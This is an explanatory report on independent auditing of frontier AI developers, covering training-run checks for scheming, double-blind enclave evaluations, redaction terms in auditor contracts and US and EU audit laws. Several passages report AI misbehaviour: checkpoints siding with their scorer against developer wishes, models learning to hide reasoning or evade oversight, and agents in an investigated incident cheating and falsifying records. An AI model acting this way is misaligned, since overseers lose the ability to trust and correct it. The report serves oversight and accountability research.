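It is useful to keep the two scales separate because an evaluator might have Access Level 3 to a model and still provide weak assurance, if there is only the company's word that its staff are using the same model. Assurance is also temporary. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A company that retrains its models every few weeks would then have to give auditors continuing access or accept that their findings will soon expire.

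### Inspecting the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that even full access to a finished model might come too late to detect scheming. According to the paper, a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed and people don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier checkpoint didn't.

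Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but thinks it likely enough that outsiders should start examining training runs now. According to MINT Lab, which publishes a digest on AI oversight, Apollo tested several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with its automatic scorer against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time. This shows that training can greatly change a model's tendencies, but it isn't an example of training hiding something, because the later checkpoint was worse and a test at the end would have caught the problem.

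The least intrusive of the three kinds of assessment Apollo proposes is testing checkpoints. The evaluator can send the company a fixed set of tests to run or, better, query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Apollo thinks companies should start running outsiders' tests on their checkpoints right away.

Tests alone can't show whether a model schemed during its actual training, which matters because training might have rewarded it for doing so. To find out, the evaluator has to inspect the training data, including the example answers the model learned to imitate, the tasks it practised on, the systems that scored it and the records of its attempts. The remedy depends on what caused the scheming. A company can remove one faulty set of examples fairly easily, but would find the problem much harder to fix if hundreds of different tasks each slightly rewarded deception. Apollo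 worries that company staff, under pressure to finish, will settle too quickly on the easy explanation.

A process review covers the developer's own decisions. When a training run goes wrong, the developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, repair a scorer or add new data, and each of these steps can be sensible. But if a company repeatedly finds alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and responds each time by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, this eventually becomes hard to distinguish from training it to hide what it thinks. An evaluator with every checkpoint and all the data could still miss the pattern without a record of what the developer saw and how it reacted. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much.

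Apollo distinguishes secrets that would be valuable to leak in bulk from those that fit into a sentence. A rival would need a huge number of transcripts to copy a model's reasoning, so a company can protect them by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. Those measures don't protect a clever training trick, which the evaluator will remember, so the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could also write instructions for an AI grader and let the company run it and report the scores, though Apollo expects the evaluator would need to see some of the data to improve the instructions.

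These assessments needn't delay a release, because outsiders can work during training. Companies also have reason to want better checks. According to MINT Lab, Anthropic has acknowledged that its own checks on training tasks for Claude Mythos Preview did not catch some problems until after the model had trained on them, and that it had not measured how well the checks worked.

The proposal calls for some caution because Apollo has an interest in such assessments becoming standard. It plans to carry them out itself, and its agreement with OpenAI in November gave it a chance to begin. The proposal also depends on when scheming arises. MINT Lab notes a comment by Alex Mallen, who found it somewhat more plausible that scheming would arise while a model is in use than during training. If that is right, auditors could inspect the training run and find nothing wrong with a model that later becomes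 dangerous, so they would still need records of how the company uses it.

### Hiding the test from the company and the model from the tester

Some tests become less useful once the company has seen them. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's interface sends the questions to the company's servers. If those questions end up in the training data of a later model, that model may score well only because it was trained on them. The company could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model, but it would then risk losing control of the weights.

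In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The company tested the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software. AVERI, which normally leaves testing to others, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

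The method relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's processor. *Auditor in a box* describes the two guarantees that such hardware offers. Whoever operates the computer can't read what is in the enclave's memory, and outsiders can check which program is running there. The pilot worked roughly as follows:

1. Google and the evaluator submitted the code they wanted to run, and both sides had to approve it.
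2. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave had loaded.
3. Google sent in the encrypted model and the evaluator sent in the encrypted questions.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. The answers left in encrypted form, and only the evaluator could read them.

Google never saw the questions or the answers, and the evaluator never saw the weights. Because the code itself may contain trade secrets, OpenMined's software lets each side hide parts of its code, but limits the hidden parts to approved operations that can't access the network. An evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it and still know that it can't send the questions out.

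MINT Lab, drawing on the partners' technical report, describes several ways the pilot fell short of this design. Rebuilding Flash-Lite entirely from open-source components would have taken too much work, so the pilot kept some Google code that outsiders could not inspect or restrict to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version, because the process uses private keys. Finally, Google's own services sign and check the attestation. The arrangement protects well against carelessness or a curious employee, but an evaluator who suspected Google itself of cheating would still have to trust the company at several points.

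An enclave could also help prove that the model an auditor tested is the one in use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose in *Attestable Audits* that safety tests be run in such hardware so that users can verify that the model they are using passed. The Gemini pilot didn't attempt this. It also gave the evaluators only black-box access, so it addressed leaked questions but not the problems that Casper and colleagues described.

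The method has advanced considerably since 2024, when Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried it with public stand-ins, the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. But Flash-Lite fits on a single processor, and the developers' next goal is to support the largest models, which need many processors working together. Slower computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The technical report cites measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia that put the slowdown below 5%, and the partners found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

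The partners presented the exercise as a trial of the method, and published the method but no safety score. With this system, the parties decide in advance who will receive the results. AVERI graded the answers from its own run and gave Google a confidential report, so the public doesn't know how Flash-Lite did.

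## Who decides what the public may read?

AVERI gave its report on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Google alone, as the two had agreed beforehand. Most auditors of AI companies also produce something for the public, and their contracts determine how much the company can control. The possible rules, from the most company control to the least, are:

1. Full approval: nobody publishes anything until the company has approved the whole text.
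2. Silent redaction: the company removes confidential information, and readers don't learn that anything is missing.
3. Disclosed redaction: the company removes confidential information, but the auditor can tell readers about the gap.
4. No control: the auditor publishes whatever it likes.

A company's right to silently redact confidential information can amount to a right to approve the whole report if it defines "confidential" broadly enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI described this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but one excerpt defined confidential information to include the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract, and another included anything an unreleased model had produced.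 A tester who promised only to protect OpenAI's confidential information would have had very little left to publish. OpenAI did approve reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

Later agreements mostly give auditors more freedom. The table lists the best-documented ones in rough order, with terms taken from Reuters, METR's reports, Apollo's announcement and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

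| Agreement | What the company controls | What the auditor can tell readers about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | The whole text | Only what OpenAI approves |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole text | Not reported |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | The whole text, though Anthropic removed nothing | That Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it |
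| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and the use of what staff say | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | The gaps, in words agreed with OpenAI, plus a summary statement |
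| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company's own non-public information | The gaps, plus a summary statement |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories of information, fixed in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

None of these auditors is free of company control, unlike an outsider who tests a product on public sale.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they can't publish any results about it. The public will therefore read only about released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent, and will have no way to learn about the internal one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will at least see them.

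### The October negotiations

In September, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters anonymously that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced much freer terms for METR.

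The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure, like the separation of METR's Anthropic team from its colleagues, would make it harder to compare companies.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

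These replies are compatible with much of what the anonymous sources said. A company can give up its veto over the text and still control most of the evidence by treating it as a trade secret. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic puts new evaluators on probation, so the company decides when an evaluator has earned the right to publish without its approval.

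### The evaluators' letter

The evaluators had already set out their own terms. On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter with more than 100 signatures, a number that had passed 200 by October. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI, signed it, as did staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio in a personal capacity. They ask for at least the following:

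1. Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
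4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The third condition permits redaction only through a time-limited process, and only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A company could not delay a report indefinitely by continuing to review it, or remove a passage only because it wasn't public yet. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting this condition. The August agreement with OpenAI did not, because it let OpenAI remove any non-public information. Transluce's agreement to publish nothing about internal-only models is also hard to reconcile with the condition.

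But the letter's signatories leave the hardest dispute unresolved. They list intellectual property as a permitted reason without explaining who decides whether an interest in it is "critical".

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the people behind the letter more than to its terms. He argues that many of the forum's twelve evaluation and research organisations share staff, advisers and funders with one another and with the industry. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. The signatories have an interest in being the evaluators whom companies let in. But their terms on redaction would be just as useful to an evaluator outside that circle.

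### What METR's redaction statement assures

METR puts a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" at the top of its reports. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

When OpenAI removed something, the investigators tried to agree with the company on a description of the gap. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused every description, METR would have had to change the statement, and readers would have known that something was wrong. OpenAI could therefore hide an important fact but not easily hide that it had done so, which gave it a reason to accept a fair description.

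A reader who trusts METR learns that people who saw the unredacted material don't think the missing parts would change the conclusions. This is useful, but readers may not be able to reach the same conclusions from what remains. A removed fact could also matter for another question, such as how well OpenAI's security team performed, without changing those conclusions. And the statement can't cover records that OpenAI never showed the investigators. METR used a similar sentence in the Frontier Risk Report for all four companies together, but readers would have learned nothing from it about a company that had taken the silent exit.

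A report can carry a clean statement and still omit a lot, as the treatment of the agents' reasoning shows. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the models' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. They used angle brackets where they weren't sure what the original meant.

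A paraphrase is usually enough to establish what an agent did next, but it is much weaker evidence of motive. One agent's reaction to finding the message board is quoted directly, beginning "OH MY GOD!", so readers can interpret it for themselves. They can't do this with a paraphrase, especially where the investigators themselves were unsure of the meaning.

Outsiders also can't easily assess OpenAI's reasons. A hundred short quotations are far too few for a rival to copy a model's reasoning, but some of the passages might have revealed how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI also removed part of the name of the agent that directed much of the cheating. The report calls it "PHASEONE[big]", so readers can at least see that something was removed.

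OpenAI gave the investigators feedback beyond its redactions, and they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Unlike redactions, these edits leave no trace. Some probably improved the report, since most authors benefit from comments by people who know the facts, but emphasis can matter as much as content. Suppose a draft said that agents had falsified entries in 7% of transcripts, though only on a small scale, and the final version said that the falsification was small in scale and limited to 7% of transcripts. The facts would be the same, but the reader would be less worried. The redaction statement doesn't cover changes like this. METR admits that its wish for future invitations affected the drafting. It could have let readers judge the effect by publishing OpenAI's comments next to its own replies, with the secrets removed.

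### When an employee tells an assessor something

A further rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team noticed a model hiding its errors but kept training it. If Apollo found the episode in the training records, it could publish without an attestation, subject to the usual redactions. If the records were unclear, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation confirming the story. If OpenAI agreed, Apollo would have a company statement, which is better evidence than the engineer's remark. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo had asked for an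 attestation and hadn't received one, but not what the engineer said.

There is a decent argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and an assessor who published rumours would deserve criticism. A company that attests to something false also takes a risk, because the falsehood is on record. But the rule is weakest when a decision left few records and the company would prefer to keep it quiet, which is when staff testimony is most valuable. Asking for the attestation could also expose the source. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on OpenAI's approved list, so OpenAI might easily guess who had talked. Only weeks before, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute about sharing information.

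How much readers learn from a refusal therefore depends on how openly Apollo can describe it. They would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement," but a lot if Apollo could add that the statement was about whether staff ignored a warning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. A pattern of refusals in Apollo's reports would be informative even without the details.

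### Legitimate secrets and embarrassing ones

Hardly anyone in this debate wants auditors to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easier to accept. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default and report enough for others to repeat their work where feasible. Yet according to a summary by UK AISI, even the Canadian institute would withhold datasets on weapons and hacking, and insights into "jailbreaks", which are ways to get round a model's safeguards.

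Companies also need some confidence that auditors will keep secrets, or they won't invite them. To protect these secrets, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff call the developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Under METR's policy, staff shouldn't make sweeping remarks about AI companies based on non-public information, so an employee who knows that no company's model can do some task shouldn't say so outside an official communication. These precautions keep some information from the public, but they also weaken the companies' case for controlling the final text, since an auditor this careful is unlikely to reveal a secret by accident.

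A single sentence can both reveal a trade secret and embarrass the company. The company can then always cite trade secrecy as its reason for withholding the sentence, and may sincerely believe it. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's promise not to withhold things from Apollo just because they are unfavourable.

An investor and corporate adviser, writing in Financial Express, proposes letting an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the company or the auditor, decide what to leave out of the public version when publication might enable harm. Companies could still correct errors and point out real security risks. The public version would still contain the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

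Outside review of these decisions seems a good idea, though most of the known disputes are about trade secrets, so the reviewer would also have to understand the business. A reviewer could ask OpenAI why thirty quotations were safe and a hundred were not. The reviewer could also fairly ask whether the company had published the same kind of detail when it was flattering. Companies would object to showing their secrets to one more outsider, and a reviewer whom the company could dismiss would not be much of an improvement.

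The committee that will receive Transluce's full report is the closest thing to such a reviewer today. Transluce can bring a dispute over redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising it with OpenAI's executives. The committee's members will be able to compare the public version with the full one, which no outside reader can do. But they sit on the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, and Transluce's announcement doesn't explicitly give them the power to overrule a redaction.

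A simpler safeguard is a fixed timetable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating problems. If readers expect a report in March and none appears, they know to ask why. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors provide for "responsible disclosure periods". These make sense if the company needs time to fix a flaw, but they would be more reassuring with a firm limit.

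### Bank examiners and crash investigators

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners. Clubic explains the reasoning: a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so someone has to be inside to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The comparison is a good argument for access but a much less helpful guide to publication. American bank regulators publish formal enforcement orders but keep most of what examiners find secret, including their reports and ratings, which the bank itself may not release.

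Banking has a special reason for this secrecy. News of a bad report could make depositors rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered. An AI company could lose customers over a bad report, but this wouldn't make its models more dangerous.

The secrecy of bank examinations is also tolerable because a regulator can order a bank to change, whereas METR can't give Anthropic orders. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, complains that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but those terms gave METR the right to publish and no power to compel changes. Publication is most of the influence METR has, so keeping its findings secret, without giving it a bank examiner's powers, would do the public little good. Anthropic deserves credit for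 letting METR publish.

Even with those powers, confidential supervision can fail without anyone outside noticing. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released examination records it normally keeps secret. They showed that its examiners had found serious weaknesses before the collapse but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors and the press could have applied some pressure if they had known, although they might have caused the run sooner.

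Air-accident investigators work much more openly. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on the cause of a crash, along with much of the evidence. Airlines and manufacturers provide experts who help establish the facts, but they don't take part in the board's analysis. The companies can submit proposed conclusions, which the board puts in the public file. Under this system, OpenAI could still have argued for a different emphasis in the Hugging Face report, but the public could have read its argument.

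The US National Transportation Safety Board does not release the audio from cockpit voice recorders, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so an airline has less reason to dispute the wording. An AI company that invites an auditor has no comparable protection, which may explain some of its caution about what the audit report says.

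The crash investigators' approach works better for an incident that is over, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because the public needs to know what happened and other developers need to know how to prevent it. The case for secrecy is stronger when an auditor finds a flaw that an attacker, or a misbehaving model, could still exploit, but only until the company fixes it. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw METR and Redwood found that affected its production safeguards. If so, security is no longer a good reason to withhold the details of those flaws, though trade secrets may still justify withholding parts of the auditors' full report on OpenAI's monitoring.

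## What do laws and standards require of auditors?

OpenAI could have refused METR and Redwood access in August, and Anthropic can stop inviting reviewers at any time. A law can make audits mandatory and set the terms that each auditor now has to negotiate, such as access and redaction. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of leading AI developers, but no developer has to hire an auditor under its law until 2028.

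California has a transparency law, SB 53, and two newer laws about auditors. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI).

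| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Voluntary code | Bill in committee | Bill in committee | Voluntary pledge |
| Who must be audited | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" (evaluation only) | Developers with such a model, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The six signatories |
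| By whom | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | – | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | As in Illinois | An organisation with a federal licence | An outside "auditor or evaluator" |
| From when | 1 January 2028 | – | August 2025 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable licence | No date |
| Access | "Materials reasonably necessary" | – | Adequate for the evaluation | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same | Not specified |
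| What the developer publishes | Summary and redacted report | How far outsiders helped assess a model | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; officials can review the redactions | Not specified |
| Internal use | Yes, through the developer's own rules | No audit, but regular risk summaries to the state | In part | Yes, through the developer's own rules | Yes, explicitly | Not specified |

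### Illinois: auditing a company's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk, such as the risk that more than 50 people die or are seriously injured in a single incident because a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Every year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

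Under SB 315, the auditor holds the company to rules that the company wrote. Suppose a company promises in its framework to survey staff on whether a model can automate research. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the survey and acted on the answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey, it also asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but SB 315 doesn't clearly require an auditor to do this. The law also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The framework has to address ten topics, so a company can't leave out a difficult one altogether, but it has a lot of freedom in how demanding to make its commitments.

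SB 315 covers systems that only the developer's staff use. The ten topics include catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how the company decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". An auditor could therefore check how a company handled a model the public had never heard of. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an auditor would have little reason to examine the Pentagon's use of a model.

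The law gives auditors weaker access rights than METR's current terms at Anthropic do. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or experiments on the model. An auditor could reasonably argue that assessing internal controls requires talking to the people who run them, but would have to persuade the company.

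The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a copy, with redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers should learn that something is missing. The Act gives the auditor no right to contest a redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so they may know no more than other readers about what was removed.

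From 2028 the Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that signed a contract late in 2028 could apparently publish its first report well into 2029.

### California organises the auditors

Much of the Illinois law is based on California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Advocates had wanted both SB 53 and a similar New York law to require audits, but the provision was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

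On 9 September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, defined a verification organisation as an AI auditor designated for its expertise by a state agency.

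SB 813's sponsor called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Illinois had passed its audit requirement two months earlier, so California was first only in setting up an organised system of verifiers. Illinois will require audits without licensing auditors, while California will keep a registry of auditors that SB 53 does not require large developers to use. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could well find one on California's registry.

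### Europe asks for evaluations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this category includes any model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Under the Act, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026.

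Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code describes only in general terms what access evaluators need.

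These evaluators examine the model. Under the Code, the company assesses whether it is following its own safety framework, whereas in Illinois an auditor will check this. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where publishing them helps to manage the risk.

The Code also covers restricted deployment rather poorly, because the duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market. A developer that plans to sell a model has to consider risks throughout the model's life, including the months before release, but a model that a company in California uses only for its own research may never come under the Act.

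### The FRONTIER Act would ask whether the safeguards are good enough

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the Illinois audit requirement almost word for word, but would also give the auditor access to staff and systems. Unlike any current American law, it would also require an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to continuously assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate, and to report at least every six months.

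The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a man-made pandemic. There is no agreed method for doing this, and two honest verifiers with the same evidence could easily disagree.

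Several provisions deal with problems that voluntary audits have run into:

- The verifier submits its report to the government and the developer simultaneously, and must describe any material limits on its scope or access. A developer couldn't withdraw quietly after a bad result, as companies could from METR's Frontier Risk Report.
- The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official, could review a redaction that a federal or state official thought too broad, and could read the unredacted report to do so.
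- The same official could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. Under this bill, OpenAI might not have been able to set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation.
- A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's use, even inside the company.

The rules on verifiers' liability are less convincing. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to make the fixes they recommended. A cautious verifier might protect itself by recommending many fixes in every report, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

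If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the bill lets it give its transparency report to the government and delay publication until it deploys the model on ordinary terms. Like SB 315, the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed its plan for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and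 colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The bill could strengthen or weaken auditing in Illinois, depending on a clause that its sponsors are still rewriting. The July version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. In November Trahan released an outline, though not the full text, that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a panel in December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws in the proposal, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

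Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a future federal law that requires equivalent or stricter audits than SB 315. Developers that comply with the designated law then count as complying with SB 315, so they might need only one audit for both governments.

### Six companies make a promise

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outsider to check it as well, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

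The third layer is the one that matters for outside scrutiny, but its requirements are loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could invite a team for six months or commission a week of tests and claim either way to have kept its promise. The outsiders report to the board committee, which could help if managers would rather ignore a problem, but reporting to the committee doesn't inform the public.

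Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI has cited the accord in support of its embedded assessments, but a company could also cite it to justify a much weaker programme.

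### Which standard would an auditor follow?

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but auditors of leading AI companies have very little guidance to follow. SB 315 also doesn't require them to state which of the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues their work reaches.

AEF-1 is the closest thing to a standard written by the evaluators themselves, and the first for third-party evaluations of the most advanced AI. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to the system, and what it discloses about the work. The AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind September's open letter on embedded evaluators, released AEF-1 at a launch event in San Diego in December 2025. Transluce's invitation to the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, included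 the phrase "a new standard for independent evaluations".

A minimum like this helps an evaluator negotiate, because a company that offers less has to explain why. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it covers evaluations of AI systems, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly examine a company's conduct. If a court had to decide in 2029 whether an audit met accepted practice, AEF-1 would be one of the few documents it could consult, though it would cover only part of what the court had to decide.

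AI companies may fill the rest of the gap themselves, and could end up writing much of the standard that their auditors apply. Under the White House Accord, the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. SB 315 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The companies' help is necessary because they know the technology best, but a standard that only they had agreed on would deserve some suspicion.

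### New York City tried an audit duty first

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

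Soon after enforcement began, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice could conclude that it was exempt, and it didn't have to tell anyone. The scheme's worst fault was that an outsider who found no report couldn't tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law, a result Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

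Employers also had good reasons not to publish their audits. A published audit showing that a tool favoured white applicants could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing was $500 to $1,500 per violation. Auditors told researchers that some employers had paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, not published it. Auditors also struggled to get data, because the employer commissioned the audit but the company that sold the tool often held the records.

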